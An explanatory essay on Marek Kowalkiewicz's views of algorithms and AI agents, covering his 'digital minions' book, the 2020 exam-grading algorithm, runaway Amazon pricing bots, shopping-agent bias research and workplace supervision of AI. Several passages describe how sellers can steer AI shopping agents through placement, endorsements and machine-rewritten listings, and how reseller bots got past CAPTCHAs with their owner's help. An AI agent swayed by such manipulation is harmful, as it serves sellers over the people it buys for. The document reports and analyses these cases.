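# Marek Kowalkiewicz on AI agents since 2024

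## The book of March 2024 and the comparison with minions

Marek Kowalkiewicz holds the chair in digital economy at the business school of Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia. He received his doctorate from Poznań University of Economics in 2006. According to QUT's staff profile, *Professor Marek Kowalkiewicz*, he has been a research fellow at Microsoft Research Asia, the founding research manager of a machine-learning laboratory in Singapore for the software company SAP, and a leader of innovation teams in Silicon Valley. His first book, *The Economy of Algorithms: AI and the Rise of the Digital Minions*, came out in March 2024 and won the technology prize at that year's Australian Business Book Awards. Written for general readers, it is about software that decides and acts where people used to. An updated Polish edition, *Sterowani algorytmami* ("Steered by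 Algorithms", 2025), was launched at the technology conference Masters & Robots. In talks and interviews since the first edition, Kowalkiewicz has applied the book's ideas to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to plan and carry out steps toward a goal with little human input.

### Algorithms and agents

An algorithm is a series of steps for getting a result. Kowalkiewicz likens it to a recipe, and the idea is far older than computers. In the Polish edition he borrows an example from Euclid. Someone wants to cover a floor of 612 by 2,006 centimetres with the largest square tiles that fit without cutting. They divide the longer side by the shorter and keep the remainder, 170, then divide 612 by 170 and keep the remainder, 102. They continue in the same way until nothing is left over. The last divisor, 34, is the side of the tile in centimetres,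 and the floor takes 18 rows of 59 tiles. A machine can follow these steps because doing so doesn't require knowing why they work.

In *The Economy of Algorithms*, Kowalkiewicz uses two examples to explain what turns such a procedure into an agent. Tax software is a tool because the user still has to file the return, which a human tax agent would do for them. NASA's Perseverance rover takes directions from Earth but makes many of its own decisions on Mars, so Kowalkiewicz counts it as an agent. The rover could hardly work otherwise, since a signal can take twenty minutes to travel one way.

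Today's AI agents add a language model to this. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the model works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Kowalkiewicz finished the English text in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, so most of the software in the book is simpler.

### Three economies and three causes

The book's title comes from a three-stage history of the economy. According to its British publisher, Bristol University Press (2024), the twentieth century had an economy of corporations. In the first two decades of this century, the internet made possible an economy of people, more often called the digital economy. An economy of algorithms is now taking shape. Slides by Kowalkiewicz (2023) assign an age and a business logic to each stage. They associate the economy of corporations with automation, scale and low cost;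 the economy of people with digitalisation and mass personalisation; and the economy of algorithms with "augmentation" and a "lifelong partnership" between business and customer.

This is rough as economic history. Corporations did not disappear when people became participants, and they own most of the software in the third period. The claim is easier to defend as a description of who takes part in the economy. In an interview for Masters & Robots' *Digital Minions in Action*, Kowalkiewicz defined the economy of algorithms as one in which algorithms and AI systems become "key participants in economic processes", taking over decisions, analysis and dealings with customers.

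At the Sydney launch, a day after the book went on sale, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), asked Kowalkiewicz: why now, if algorithms are thousands of years old? The transcript, UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Economy of Algorithms*, is the fullest record of Kowalkiewicz defending the book against an expert. He gave three causes. Networks now connect algorithms to each other, to people and to organisations worldwide. Algorithms have become more sophisticated and therefore more autonomous, although he immediately added that he would always want a human in the loop. And businesses have only recently worked out how to make money from these two developments.

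The third cause best explains the timing. Kowalkiewicz conceded that the first could have taken effect earlier, and capable software tends to stay in the laboratory when it has no paying customer. He gave no figures for any of the three causes, so his explanation remains plausible but rough.

Walsh also wondered whether the book should have been called *The Economy of AI*. Kowalkiewicz disagreed because very simple programs had already caused large effects, including two bots that drove up the price of a book on Amazon. He added that the meaning of "AI" keeps changing, and much of what he taught under that name twenty years ago is now considered standard programming. He also insisted that the book describes the present and makes no forecasts, but one reviewer, Datta (2024), in *What algorithms can do*, praised it as "a speculative look at where this new economy could go".

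### Why minions

The minions of the *Despicable Me* films are small yellow henchmen who work for a villain named Gru. They are numerous and eager to help, and things go wrong around them. Near the end of the Sydney event, Kowalkiewicz explained the comparison by saying that if you tell minions to build a house, they start building, but if you leave to get a coffee, you come back to a fire.

Kowalkiewicz says software shares two traits with minions. It is eager, starting when told and never tiring, and it causes trouble when nobody is watching. He said algorithms "tend to be very reliable when we look at them", and that disasters begin when we look away. He asked the audience not to take this too literally.

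In the Masters & Robots interview, Kowalkiewicz illustrated the comparison with a robot vacuum cleaner, which sucks up charger cables or gets stuck under the furniture while its owner is out. The machine runs the same program whether or not anyone is home, but when the owner is out, nobody is there to move the cable. On a sober reading, the comparison is about having a person at hand to step in, and it rests on the software behaving the same whether or not anyone is watching. In the same interview, Kowalkiewicz said such systems work well about 80 percent of the time, with disaster possible in the other 20, a rule of thumb for which he cited no measurement. The owner has Gru's role of "making sure our digital Minions don't create chaos".

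The name "minions" also plays on the old joke about welcoming our computer overlords. "I for one, welcome our digital minions", Kowalkiewicz told the Sydney audience. Walsh had relayed a question about what keeps companies from using AI, and Kowalkiewicz answered that people do not understand it and expect something more reliable and more magical than they get. Unlike an overlord, who knows best and gives the orders, a minion takes orders and needs checking, so the word lowers expectations and leaves a person in charge.

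The range of software that "minions" covers is less clear. In Sydney, Kowalkiewicz used "digital minions" to mean algorithms in general. When QUT announced the book, it quoted a narrower definition, "autonomous algorithms that are capable of doing jobs for us", particularly dull and repetitive ones. Later, when Kowalkiewicz made the video *The Rise of Digital Minions* for a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the centre's abstract defined them as "AI-powered agents".

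A one-line pricing rule and an agent built on a language model are very different to supervise. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what it will do, but this is currently impossible with a language model. The Polish edition mentions that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a large team trying to find out how its own model works. Using one word for both suits a popular book, but advice that is good for the pricing rule may be useless for the agent.

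### What "agency" means here

Kowalkiewicz gradually came to accept that algorithms have agency. In a list of predictions for 2019, he treated it as an open question for academics whether algorithms are "just tools" in the computer scientist's sense or something more. In August 2020, students in London marched against an algorithm that had set their exam grades. He told Walsh he was baffled at first that anyone would argue with a piece of code. In the book's introduction, he identifies these protests as the moment he decided that algorithms had become more than instructions for computers, because they now shape how people live and work.

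He concluded that the economy needs a third category of actor beside people and corporations. He admitted in Sydney that this is not easy for someone with technical training to accept, but he thinks the usual alternative, likening software to human beings, is worse. A separate category also raises questions that nobody would otherwise ask. He showed a video in which a police officer tries to stop a driverless car and the car moves off. Cruise, which operated the car, said it was only heading for a safe place to stop. The police issued no citation, and Kowalkiewicz wondered whom they could have issued it to.

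"Agency" in this argument means the ability to act in some setting, on somebody's behalf, without supervision at every step. It comes in degrees, and people hand it over. Kowalkiewicz writes in the introduction that "we are giving more agency to technology". Something can have agency without having wishes or experiences, as the Mars rover does. Kowalkiewicz also uses the introduction to warn against reading too much into independent behaviour. Our ancestors would have taken a self-chopping pickaxe for something divine or devilish, and Kowalkiewicz suspects that we may be making the same mistake with algorithms.

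Kowalkiewicz warns against humanising software, but his own vocabulary sometimes does just that. He compares software to minions, cartoon characters with faces, moods and a wish to please. QUT quotes him describing AI as algorithms with an extra "independent thinking" ability, and the Polish edition describes the language model GPT-4.5 as understanding context as a human does. His economic argument does not depend on software having human qualities. If a program's choices move money or traffic without a person approving each one, they matter to everyone else in the market, whatever is happening inside the program.

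However, a separate category could let firms avoid liability, a risk that came up in Sydney. Walsh mentioned Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer false information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that its statements did not bind the company. Kowalkiewicz disagreed, saying the chatbot was obviously software that the business had released to its customers. So he wants a new category for describing the economy, but he does not want firms to use it to shift their liabilities. He said these relationships need clarifying but did not say how.

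### The exam grades of 2020

The pandemic kept school-leavers in England from sitting the final examinations on which university offers depend, so the regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades instead. As Kowalkiewicz describes the method, Ofqual started from teachers' predicted grades and each pupil's rank within the school, then added the school's grade distribution over the previous three years and earlier results in each subject. Where more than fifteen pupils took a subject, Ofqual ignored the predicted grades, and the school's past results determined the outcome. It used only the predictions for groups of fifteen or fewer.

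At a school with twenty mathematics pupils and no A in the subject for three years, the best mathematician in a decade, ranked first and predicted an A, could not get one. A nearby private school with eight mathematics pupils kept all its teachers' optimistic predictions. By Kowalkiewicz's figures, nearly 36 percent of results were one grade below the teachers' predictions, and 3 percent were two grades below. About 15,000 students lost their place at their first-choice university. Hundreds protested outside the Department for Education on 16 August, and the next day Ofqual gave way and accepted the teachers' grades.

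Walsh asked whether an economy of algorithms would have people protesting in the streets all the time. Kowalkiewicz hoped his book would help prevent that. He said people protest partly because they don't understand how limited algorithms are, and because designers fail to foresee the consequences. Programs that learn from data make this harder, since nobody writes their rules by hand.

Walsh, by contrast, argued that the algorithm did exactly what its specification required, which was to reproduce the grade distribution of earlier years. He rejected the claim by Boris Johnson, then prime minister, that "mutant algorithms" were to blame. Reproducing the distribution prevented grade inflation across the country but punished hard-working pupils at schools where nobody had ever got top marks. In 2020 pupils could also no longer ask for another human examiner, as they could in earlier years.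 Walsh thought even a perfect algorithm, more accurate than any examiner, would have caused anger, because taking people out of the process exposed how much of a young person's future depended on one set of grades.

Walsh has the stronger argument, and the book supports it, since Kowalkiewicz writes that the algorithm was meant to keep the distribution as it had been. It is fair to call the harm to individual pupils unintended, but a public that understood the formula perfectly would still have had no examiner to appeal to. Kowalkiewicz did not dispute the point. He said the book had developed an unplanned theme, that people learn what they value through automation, often because it gets those values wrong.

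The case also fits the minion comparison badly. Ofqual, the regulator, chose the method, ran it and published the results, so the algorithm was not left unsupervised. Nor was the software an agent by the test of the tax return and the rover, because it produced grades and officials decided to make them final. If the algorithm was anyone's minion, it was Ofqual's. The students were not in Gru's position, because they were harmed by the algorithm without having given it any orders. In the Polish edition Kowalkiewicz retells the story for managers, as a warning against buying "intelligent" systems and handing them key decisions. That warning is sound for Ofqual but less useful to the people affected by such decisions.

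### Where else Walsh pressed

A smaller disagreement concerned how much the software understands. Before ChatGPT existed, Kowalkiewicz tried GPT-3, an earlier model, in a pub session where his students invented business ideas. One challenge was to make sumo wrestling more exciting. In Sydney he credited the model with the idea of a rotating stage and said that computer scientists were astonished by the knowledge this required, while business people shrugged. Walsh recalled that the model had also suggested giving the audience gloves so that they could join in, and pointed out that sumo has no punching. In the Polish edition, a student comes up with the moving mat, and the gloves are the model's only answer. That version gives much weaker evidence of understanding, and the model's answer seems rather like a minion's, because it is prompt and cheerful but misunderstands the sport.

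The two also discussed HustleGPT, a 2023 craze in which people gave ChatGPT a budget of 100 dollars and promised to carry out whatever legal money-making plan it produced. After sixty days, participants had listed 275 ventures, of which 23 were earning any money. The craze collapsed around the time the book went to print. Kowalkiewicz was interested in the reversal of roles. The chatbot could not act in the world, so people acted for it and obeyed "the digital master".

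Kowalkiewicz said he was convinced that the minions would never be good enough to do without people, because technology can go wrong in more ways than anyone can predict and somebody has to be there "operating the off switch". Walsh congratulated humanity on keeping a small role. Some evidence supported Kowalkiewicz, since attempts to run organisations entirely as software had so far produced nothing sustainable. But those experiments covered only a few years, which is too short a time to show that people will always be needed.

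Walsh's hardest question was how people keep their own agency when a few very large companies control the algorithms. Kowalkiewicz replied that Facebook and TikTok were setting rules that governments ought to set, and that he was now putting "a lot of hope" in public institutions, especially in Europe. Later in 2024 he told Masters & Robots that regulation always arrives late, that nobody should rely on it alone, and that teaching people how AI works mattered much more. The two positions are compatible, but his emphasis had shifted from public institutions to education, and the exam case is evidence against that shift. The students on Great Smith Street already knew what the formula had done to them, but they got their grades back because a public body had made the decision and could be pushed into reversing it within a day.

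## 2024: software that buys and chooses for people

A regulator used the exam algorithm of 2020, and the students it graded had no say in how it ran. In 2024 Kowalkiewicz also talked about software that people use to compare, choose and pay on their behalf. He told Masters & Robots that these "algorithmic customers" were growing in number and that companies would have to learn to deal with them.

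### Selling to a refrigerator

Businesses call selling to other businesses B2B and selling to consumers B2C. In *How AI Agents Will Change The Way We Work*, an episode of the What's the BUZZ? podcast, Kowalkiewicz added an A for algorithm. In "business to algorithm to consumer", or B2A2C, a program sits between the company and the consumer. His example is someone in a kitchen who asks Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to deal with a company on their behalf. The company's offers also go through Alexa, so they reach the person only if Alexa passes them on.

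Sellers therefore have to influence the software first. A few years ago, when Kowalkiewicz told his mother about refrigerators that restock themselves, she asked how anyone would advertise to a fridge that decides which beer or milk to buy. According to the UNSW Centre for Ideas transcript of the Sydney launch, he thinks the question is less odd than it sounds, because companies already do something similar with Google. They work out how it ranks web pages and adjust their own to reach the top. He considers this behavioural marketing aimed at an algorithm, and said it comes close to an attack on the software, though marketers would not use that word.

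The comparison is only partly right, because people still choose from the list a search engine gives them, so a page that games the ranking gets only their attention. A listing that games a shopping agent gets the sale, perhaps without anyone having looked at the alternatives. Kowalkiewicz also asked Masters & Robots whether people and bots should see the same products online, or whether shops should reserve some for people.

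### The book about flies

Kowalkiewicz's favourite warning about markets full of software dates from 2011, when Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic by Peter Lawrence. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, Amazon had fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

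Eisen found that each of the two sellers was setting its price by a fixed rule. One seller, profnath, charged 99.83 percent of its rival's price, according to Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), which made its copy slightly cheaper. The rival, bordeebook, charged 1.270589 times profnath's price, according to Eisen, as quoted in Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. Kowalkiewicz believes bordeebook charged more because it never had the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, with the markup covering the cost.

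Each rule is harmless on its own, but together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each round. Kowalkiewicz rounded the rules to 99 and 127 percent, which makes the factor about 1.257. With his figures, a book that starts at $100 costs about $126 after one round, $158 after two and $990 after ten, and passes $2 million in the 44th. With the exact multipliers, it passes $2 million in 42 rounds, or six weeks at one round a day. The recorded prices fit this arithmetic, since the climb from the $2,198,177.95 that Eisen first saw to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April is almost exactly ten rounds.

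Then someone at profnath noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's price followed to $134.97. Kowalkiewicz called the situation a deadlock, which in programming means that programs are stuck waiting for each other. It was closer to the opposite, a runaway loop in which prices kept rising because the two multipliers, multiplied together, came to more than 1 and neither rule set a maximum price.

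He tells the story to show that a human has to step in. But Anderson found that by 23 April the price had risen again, to $237.19, apparently because whoever corrected it had left the rules unchanged. A maximum price in either rule would have prevented the episode, even with no one watching.

### The reseller and his bots

In Sydney, Kowalkiewicz showed a 2022 video of a YouTuber known as Botter Boy Nova, who buys sports shoes that are in short supply and resells them. About two dozen of his shopping bots were trying to check out when they ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. The bots could not solve it, so they passed it to their owner, who did the puzzles and handed the task back. Two of the bots got the shoes. Kowalkiewicz joked that the bots had hired Botter Boy Nova, but he also calls him a "digital minion master", someone who commands a small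 army of programs for his own benefit. Other people can do the same, because a website rents out such bots for half an hour to a week.

The CAPTCHA established that a human was present, but not that he was one customer rather than twenty-four. Kowalkiewicz mentioned that people now also use bots to get Taylor Swift tickets and national-park campsites, and he asked whether to stop them or give everyone the same technology. The second option does little for scarce goods, even if it sounds fairer. If every fan rented two dozen bots, there would be no more tickets than before, and each fan would have the same chance of getting one as if nobody had bots, but would have paid the rental fee.

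### The boterfly effect

Kowalkiewicz told What's the BUZZ? that agents built on generative AI come up with ideas their owners would not have had, whereas the sneaker bots only carried out orders. Suppose a smart fridge suggests a particular brand of ice cream to its owner. "You think you're prompting them, but perhaps they're prompting you now", he said. The owner builds on the bot's suggestion, and one choice leads to another. He calls this the "boterfly effect", after the butterfly whose wingbeat leads to a storm. He thought it good in some situations and worrying in others.

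He had no real case to offer, and the name is grander than what he showed. The question of whose idea the purchase was is more interesting than the storm. Someone who liked the ice cream and now buys it every week will probably remember choosing it. Shops have always made suggestions, but customers know that a shop wants to sell, whereas a suggestion from their own fridge looks like advice.

Companies now sell this as a feature. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes Dots, the company's personal agents, as assistants that find ways to help "before you ask". In one example, a Dot detects that a television bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the owner agrees. Hardly anyone would object to help with a refund, but the same feature could also suggest buying ice cream.

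### What can go wrong for consumers

Masters & Robots asked Kowalkiewicz about the dangers of relying too much on algorithms. He began with privacy, since software can constantly monitor what people do. He said it can also manipulate their preferences and so steer what they buy, and that algorithms can reinforce social inequality and lead to discrimination.

He said more about choices that companies choose to remove. His example was Amazon Go, a chain of shops that he said refused cash by policy, although the technology didn't require it. Similarly, the maker of a smart fridge could let it order food only from certain sellers. He said that AI itself won't take control, but that technology companies' decisions can greatly affect people's freedom to choose.

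This is the most useful of his warnings, but the comparison with minions helps least here. A minion causes trouble because nobody is watching it, whereas a fridge that orders only from its maker's partners is working as the maker intended, so its owner wouldn't find a fault by watching it.

Kowalkiewicz said there was no definitive answer about which decisions to hand over. Some people will happily delegate their shopping, and others will want to do it themselves. It also depends on the decision, which can range from a simple one, such as subscribing to everyday products, to the choice of a child's school. He hoped people would keep the ability to choose and not have to rely entirely on algorithms.

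### What shopping agents pick

The question from Kowalkiewicz's mother now has something like an experimental answer. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They took the listings from Amazon in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. They gave an AI agent a screenshot of the page and asked it to choose a product that would suit a typical person.

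For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews, and whether it carried a tag such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because they assigned the tags at random, a tagged product's extra sales could not be due to its quality.

To separate the effects, they fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in the economics of choice. The model gives each product a score that adds up the contributions of position, tags, price and so on. The chance that the agent picks a product is *e* raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the eight products' scores. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" tag added 1.897 to the score, which multiplies a product's odds by about 6.7. With the tag, a product that had a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would have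 odds of 6.7 to 9, a chance of about 43 percent.

The table shows how three changes affected a product that the agent would otherwise have picked 10 percent of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

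Position strongly affected which products the models chose. All three favoured the top row, and for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product there from the bottom row offset roughly a doubling of its price. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, and Claude the two in the middle. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. When the instruction also told it to put price first, the agent became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag, though some of the position effect remained.

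Sellers can exploit this. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. In three quarters of cases, the rewrite made no significant difference. In the rest, the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points of market share for a phone cover.

This evidence suggests that sellers can sell to shopping agents better by getting a product into the top row, earning the shop's endorsement and having a machine rewrite the description than by buying an ad label, which slightly lowers a product's chances if its position stays the same. The shop controls position and endorsements, which gives the platform a lot of power over what other people's agents buy.

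The models also made different choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular Fitbit 45 percent of the time, while the other two chose it only about 25 percent of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could suddenly lose customers without having changed anything.

These results come from a simplified shop with no product pages and a shopper with no particular wishes. The researchers did not test people on the same pages. They note that people also favour top positions and endorsed products, and that the agents were roughly as sensitive to price as human shoppers. The experiment therefore shows that agents have biases, but not that they choose worse than people.

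The models are old by now, but the pattern has lasted through at least one generation. In a December 2025 revision, Allouah and colleagues reported that agents had improved at simple tasks with one clearly best answer, but strong position effects remained. Their poster on the later work, which covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, lists the same effects of position and tags. Cherep, Ma and colleagues ran separate consumer-choice experiments for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2026) and also found agents to be "strongly biased choosers", even though software lacks the mental limits that shape human biases.

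### Muse and Dots

By late 2026 ordinary consumers could have such an agent. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and within six weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200, so people were not using it only for small purchases. OpenAI's Dots, which can also make purchases through the accounts a user connects, were first available on a $100-a-month plan. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

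Both companies keep a human in the loop, as Kowalkiewicz recommends. Muse presents the total for approval before it pays (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for Dots to pay, available at first only to US subscribers on the more expensive plan. Every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

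Approving purchases at checkout protects owners from buying the 24-million-dollar book. It does much less about the biases that Allouah and colleagues measured, because those affect the agent's earlier choice of one product out of eight. An owner who checks the basket sees a reasonable stapler at a reasonable price. To catch the bias, they would have to look at the seven staplers the agent rejected, and the agent would then save them little work.

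Steele reports that some retailers and service providers have banned AI agents from their platforms, which is one answer to Kowalkiewicz's question about what bots should see. Meta, by contrast, is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. This would add a second algorithm to Kowalkiewicz's chain.

Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Osmonbekov points out that Muse gives the company more influence over which sellers people discover. This is similar to the fridge with its set list of sellers, though milder. No evidence has emerged that Muse favours anyone. A uniform fee would give Meta no reason to prefer one shop over another, but it would give Meta a reason to want people to buy something rather than nothing. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, sees a possible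 conflict of interests because a digital butler that works well ends up between its user and everything they buy.

### Literacy against regulation

Kowalkiewicz's preferred remedy is AI literacy. In the Masters & Robots interview, he warned against hoping for too much from regulation. He said people should learn that generative AI can produce false information, verify its results, and ask what happens to their data and why.

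Such knowledge would help someone using the agents in the experiment, who could at least tell their agent to put price first. It helps much less where a company has removed the alternative. If a fridge orders from only three shops, an owner who understands why still can't make it order from others. The knowledge would have been useful before they bought the fridge, provided that another manufacturer sold one without that restriction.

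Kowalkiewicz's answer was that when enough people ask critical questions, they can influence the market and force companies to offer more transparent and ethical products. The way the new agents work gives this some support. In a *Vogue Business* survey that Sataua cites, only 31 percent of respondents would let an AI agent do their shopping, and 72 percent would not share their card details with one. ChatGPT Wallet keeps card details from the agent. Meta says it will not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, and it lets users opt out of having their interactions used for training. It is hard to prove that customers' distrust produced these features, but companies would have had less reason to advertise them if they had been sure of their customers' trust.

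Customers can only object to what they can see, though. They know whether an agent asks for their card number, but they usually don't know why it chose one television over another, and at present nobody has to tell them. In LaMontagne's article *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, says that without a disclosure requirement, AI platforms can accept money for advertising and don't have to tell consumers what is driving a recommendation.

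LaMontagne also describes an alternative, the "bring-your-own" agent, which a consumer controls and takes from shop to shop. Economists contrast it with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which belongs to the platform or the shop, like the shoes a bowling alley rents out. Informed customers could switch to an agent of their own, but it may be harder to set up, some retailers may not accept it, and nobody has settled who would pay for it.

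Kowalkiewicz seems wrong to rank education far above regulation for this market, because a rule that made companies disclose what influences an agent's choices would give educated customers information they could use. His own example also suggests that regulation matters. He thought it might limit restrictive fridges in Europe and worried more about the United States and Australia, where shoppers are presumably no less educated.

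## 2024: supervising AI at work

Shoppers mostly have to take an agent as its maker designed it, but employers can decide which software their staff use, for which tasks, and who checks the results. Kowalkiewicz advised employers on these choices in two conversations in 2024, one with the futurist Ross Dawson in March and the other in the What's the BUZZ? episode on agents, which its host, Andreas Welsch, published on 12 August.

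### Why people stop checking

Kowalkiewicz described to Dawson a danger that arises because most of what generative systems produce is good enough. People who check many outputs and find nothing wrong start to check less and eventually stop, so they don't notice when a very bad one comes along.

If this is right, a better tool can do more harm. Suppose a tool gets ten reports in a hundred badly wrong. Staff know this and catch nine of them, so one gets through. The tool then improves until two reports in a hundred are bad, but staff relax and catch only a quarter of those, so an average of 1.5 get through.

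Some evidence supports the middle step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. But *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they do check, for example by comparing an answer with other online sources. These are self-reports, though, and looking up one answer at home is easier than reviewing a hundred reports a month at work.

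Kowalkiewicz also gave a technical reason for caution. A database returns stored facts, whereas a generative model produces probable text. If a clerk asks a database what a customer owes, it returns the recorded amount or an error. A language model with no access to the record builds an answer by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the text so far, and a made-up amount can read as smoothly as the correct one. A firm therefore shouldn't use a generative model as its source for anything that has one exact answer on record, such as account balances, payroll or stock levels. Drafting and brainstorming are safer because many different texts would do.

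Agents complicate this rule because they can look up the balance in the database and pass it on. The number then comes from the record, but the model still picks which record to open and how to report the number, so someone has to check both steps.

### The driver and the label

Kowalkiewicz's main remedy is a human in the loop, a person who checks what the software does or can stop it. He told What's the BUZZ? that most uses of AI need one. He compared this person to the driver of a Tesla in self-driving mode, who still has to watch the road and be able to take over, because falling asleep could be fatal.

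*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) had already applied the driving comparison to workers whose AI seems so good that they follow its recommendations without thinking. Kowalkiewicz tells the driver to stay awake, but Dell'Acqua is more pessimistic and treats inattention as a predictable response to good AI, which firms have to allow for when they design the work. Mistakes are also harder to spot in an office than on the road. A driver can see the car leaving its lane, but a wrong figure in a finished report looks just like the right ones.

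Kowalkiewicz also wants every system to carry a sticker with "AI nutrition facts". Buyers of a business system that uses generative AI would learn from it that some outputs may be less reliable than those of ordinary software but may also be more creative, and could decide whether that suits them. Earlier in the episode, Welsch had asked what fruit AI would be. Kowalkiewicz said he wanted it to be an apple, which everyone has tasted and knows how to use, but that for now it was an unusual fruit that probably didn't have a name.

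Twilio, which helps businesses automate their communications with customers, had already announced such labels in August 2023, as Axios reported in *"Nutrition labels" aim to boost trust in AI* (2023). According to the business school IMD, Twilio even called them "AI Nutrition Facts". The labels show customers which models Twilio uses, whether those models train on customer data and whether the features are optional, according to a summary by the Benton Institute.

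A company can look up those facts, but reliability, which Kowalkiewicz cares about, is harder to put on a label. A food label gives grams of sugar, while a warning that outputs may be less reliable gives no quantity. Kelley and colleagues also found that the public is already well aware that generative AI makes mistakes. A more useful label would give the system's error rate on a particular task and describe its typical errors.

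Welsch wondered whether everyone would end up reviewing work instead of creating it. Kowalkiewicz accepted the premise and said that if AI takes over answering questions, "perhaps our new job is questioning the answers". He said this calls for more curiosity and sharper critical thinking, because the outputs "look okay". He also mentioned new studies in which people became less productive with generative AI, and blamed a lack of training. Reviewing may be part of the cause. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with coding agents, reports that most participants found supervision demanding even when their workload fell. It advises managers to count supervision as work and leave time for it.

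### Shadow AI and phantom AI

Managers can't arrange supervision for AI they don't know about. For some years, Kowalkiewicz had seen employees automate parts of their own jobs and then hesitate to tell their teams or managers. He calls this shadow AI, and chatbots have reduced the skill it takes. Fortune (2023) reported a similar warning from Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton.

The firm suffers when such a person leaves. Suppose an analyst has automated enough to do the work of three people. Their manager, who thinks the analyst works by hand like everyone else, hires one replacement. Output falls by two thirds and nobody can say why, because only the analyst knew about the prompts and scripts.

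Kowalkiewicz advises employers to "never ever fire somebody who automates their job". He had come across at least one firm that did, and called it the worst decision ever. He would promote such people, train them and help them build bigger teams. This makes sense as an incentive, because employees who see a colleague fired for automating their job will keep quiet about their own methods, and the firm then can't copy the good ones or catch the bad ones.

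"Never" goes too far, though. Welsch pointed out that employees who enter confidential information into ChatGPT on their own phones send it outside the company's control. A firm can reward someone for automating the monthly report and still discipline them for uploading client files to do it. Also, only the employee who built a secret automation can supervise it, and that employee has the most reason to believe it works.

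Kowalkiewicz also described the reverse situation, in which colleagues wrongly believe that AI did someone's work. He calls this phantom AI, after the phantom limbs that some amputees feel. In his article *Phantom AI* (2024), he recalls a person he trusts complaining that a colleague, "John", was cheating with ChatGPT. Kowalkiewicz knew that John had done the work himself. He admits he keeps catching himself making the same assumption, and says there is no reliable way to detect AI-written text. Such accusations can also harm job applicants and students.

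He suggests clear rules on AI use, training, openness about who uses which tools, and a fair process for complaints. He also suggests that managers judge the quality of the work rather than how someone produced it, as long as they followed the rules. That is hard to reconcile with the nutrition label, which is meant to show people how an output was produced. A reviewer who knows that a model drafted a report can check whether its sources exist, which they would rarely need to do with a colleague's own draft. Openness works better than judging quality alone, because reviewers then know what to look for and don't have to guess about John.

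### The automation nobody watches

Welsch asked for an example of automated decisions that work well. Kowalkiewicz said he could easily list fifty disasters, but that successes are far more common and people stop noticing them. He named car safety systems such as automatic braking and lane following, air travel, spam filters, fraud detection and supply-chain optimisation. He said hardly anyone checks their card transactions for fraud any more. He pointed out that none of his examples involved generative AI. His own team used it happily for scenario planning, but he thought industry would have to wait to find out where the technology fits.

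Most of the systems on the list work well without supervision, which is awkward for someone who compares software to minions. A spam filter, for example, does one narrow job with a right answer, so its operator can count mistakes over millions of messages without reading each one. Its mistakes also usually do little harm and get noticed. A user finds the missing email in the spam folder, just as a cardholder calls the bank about a blocked payment. An AI agent that writes reports or changes a company's files does something different each time, and there may be nobody to notice a mistake and complain.

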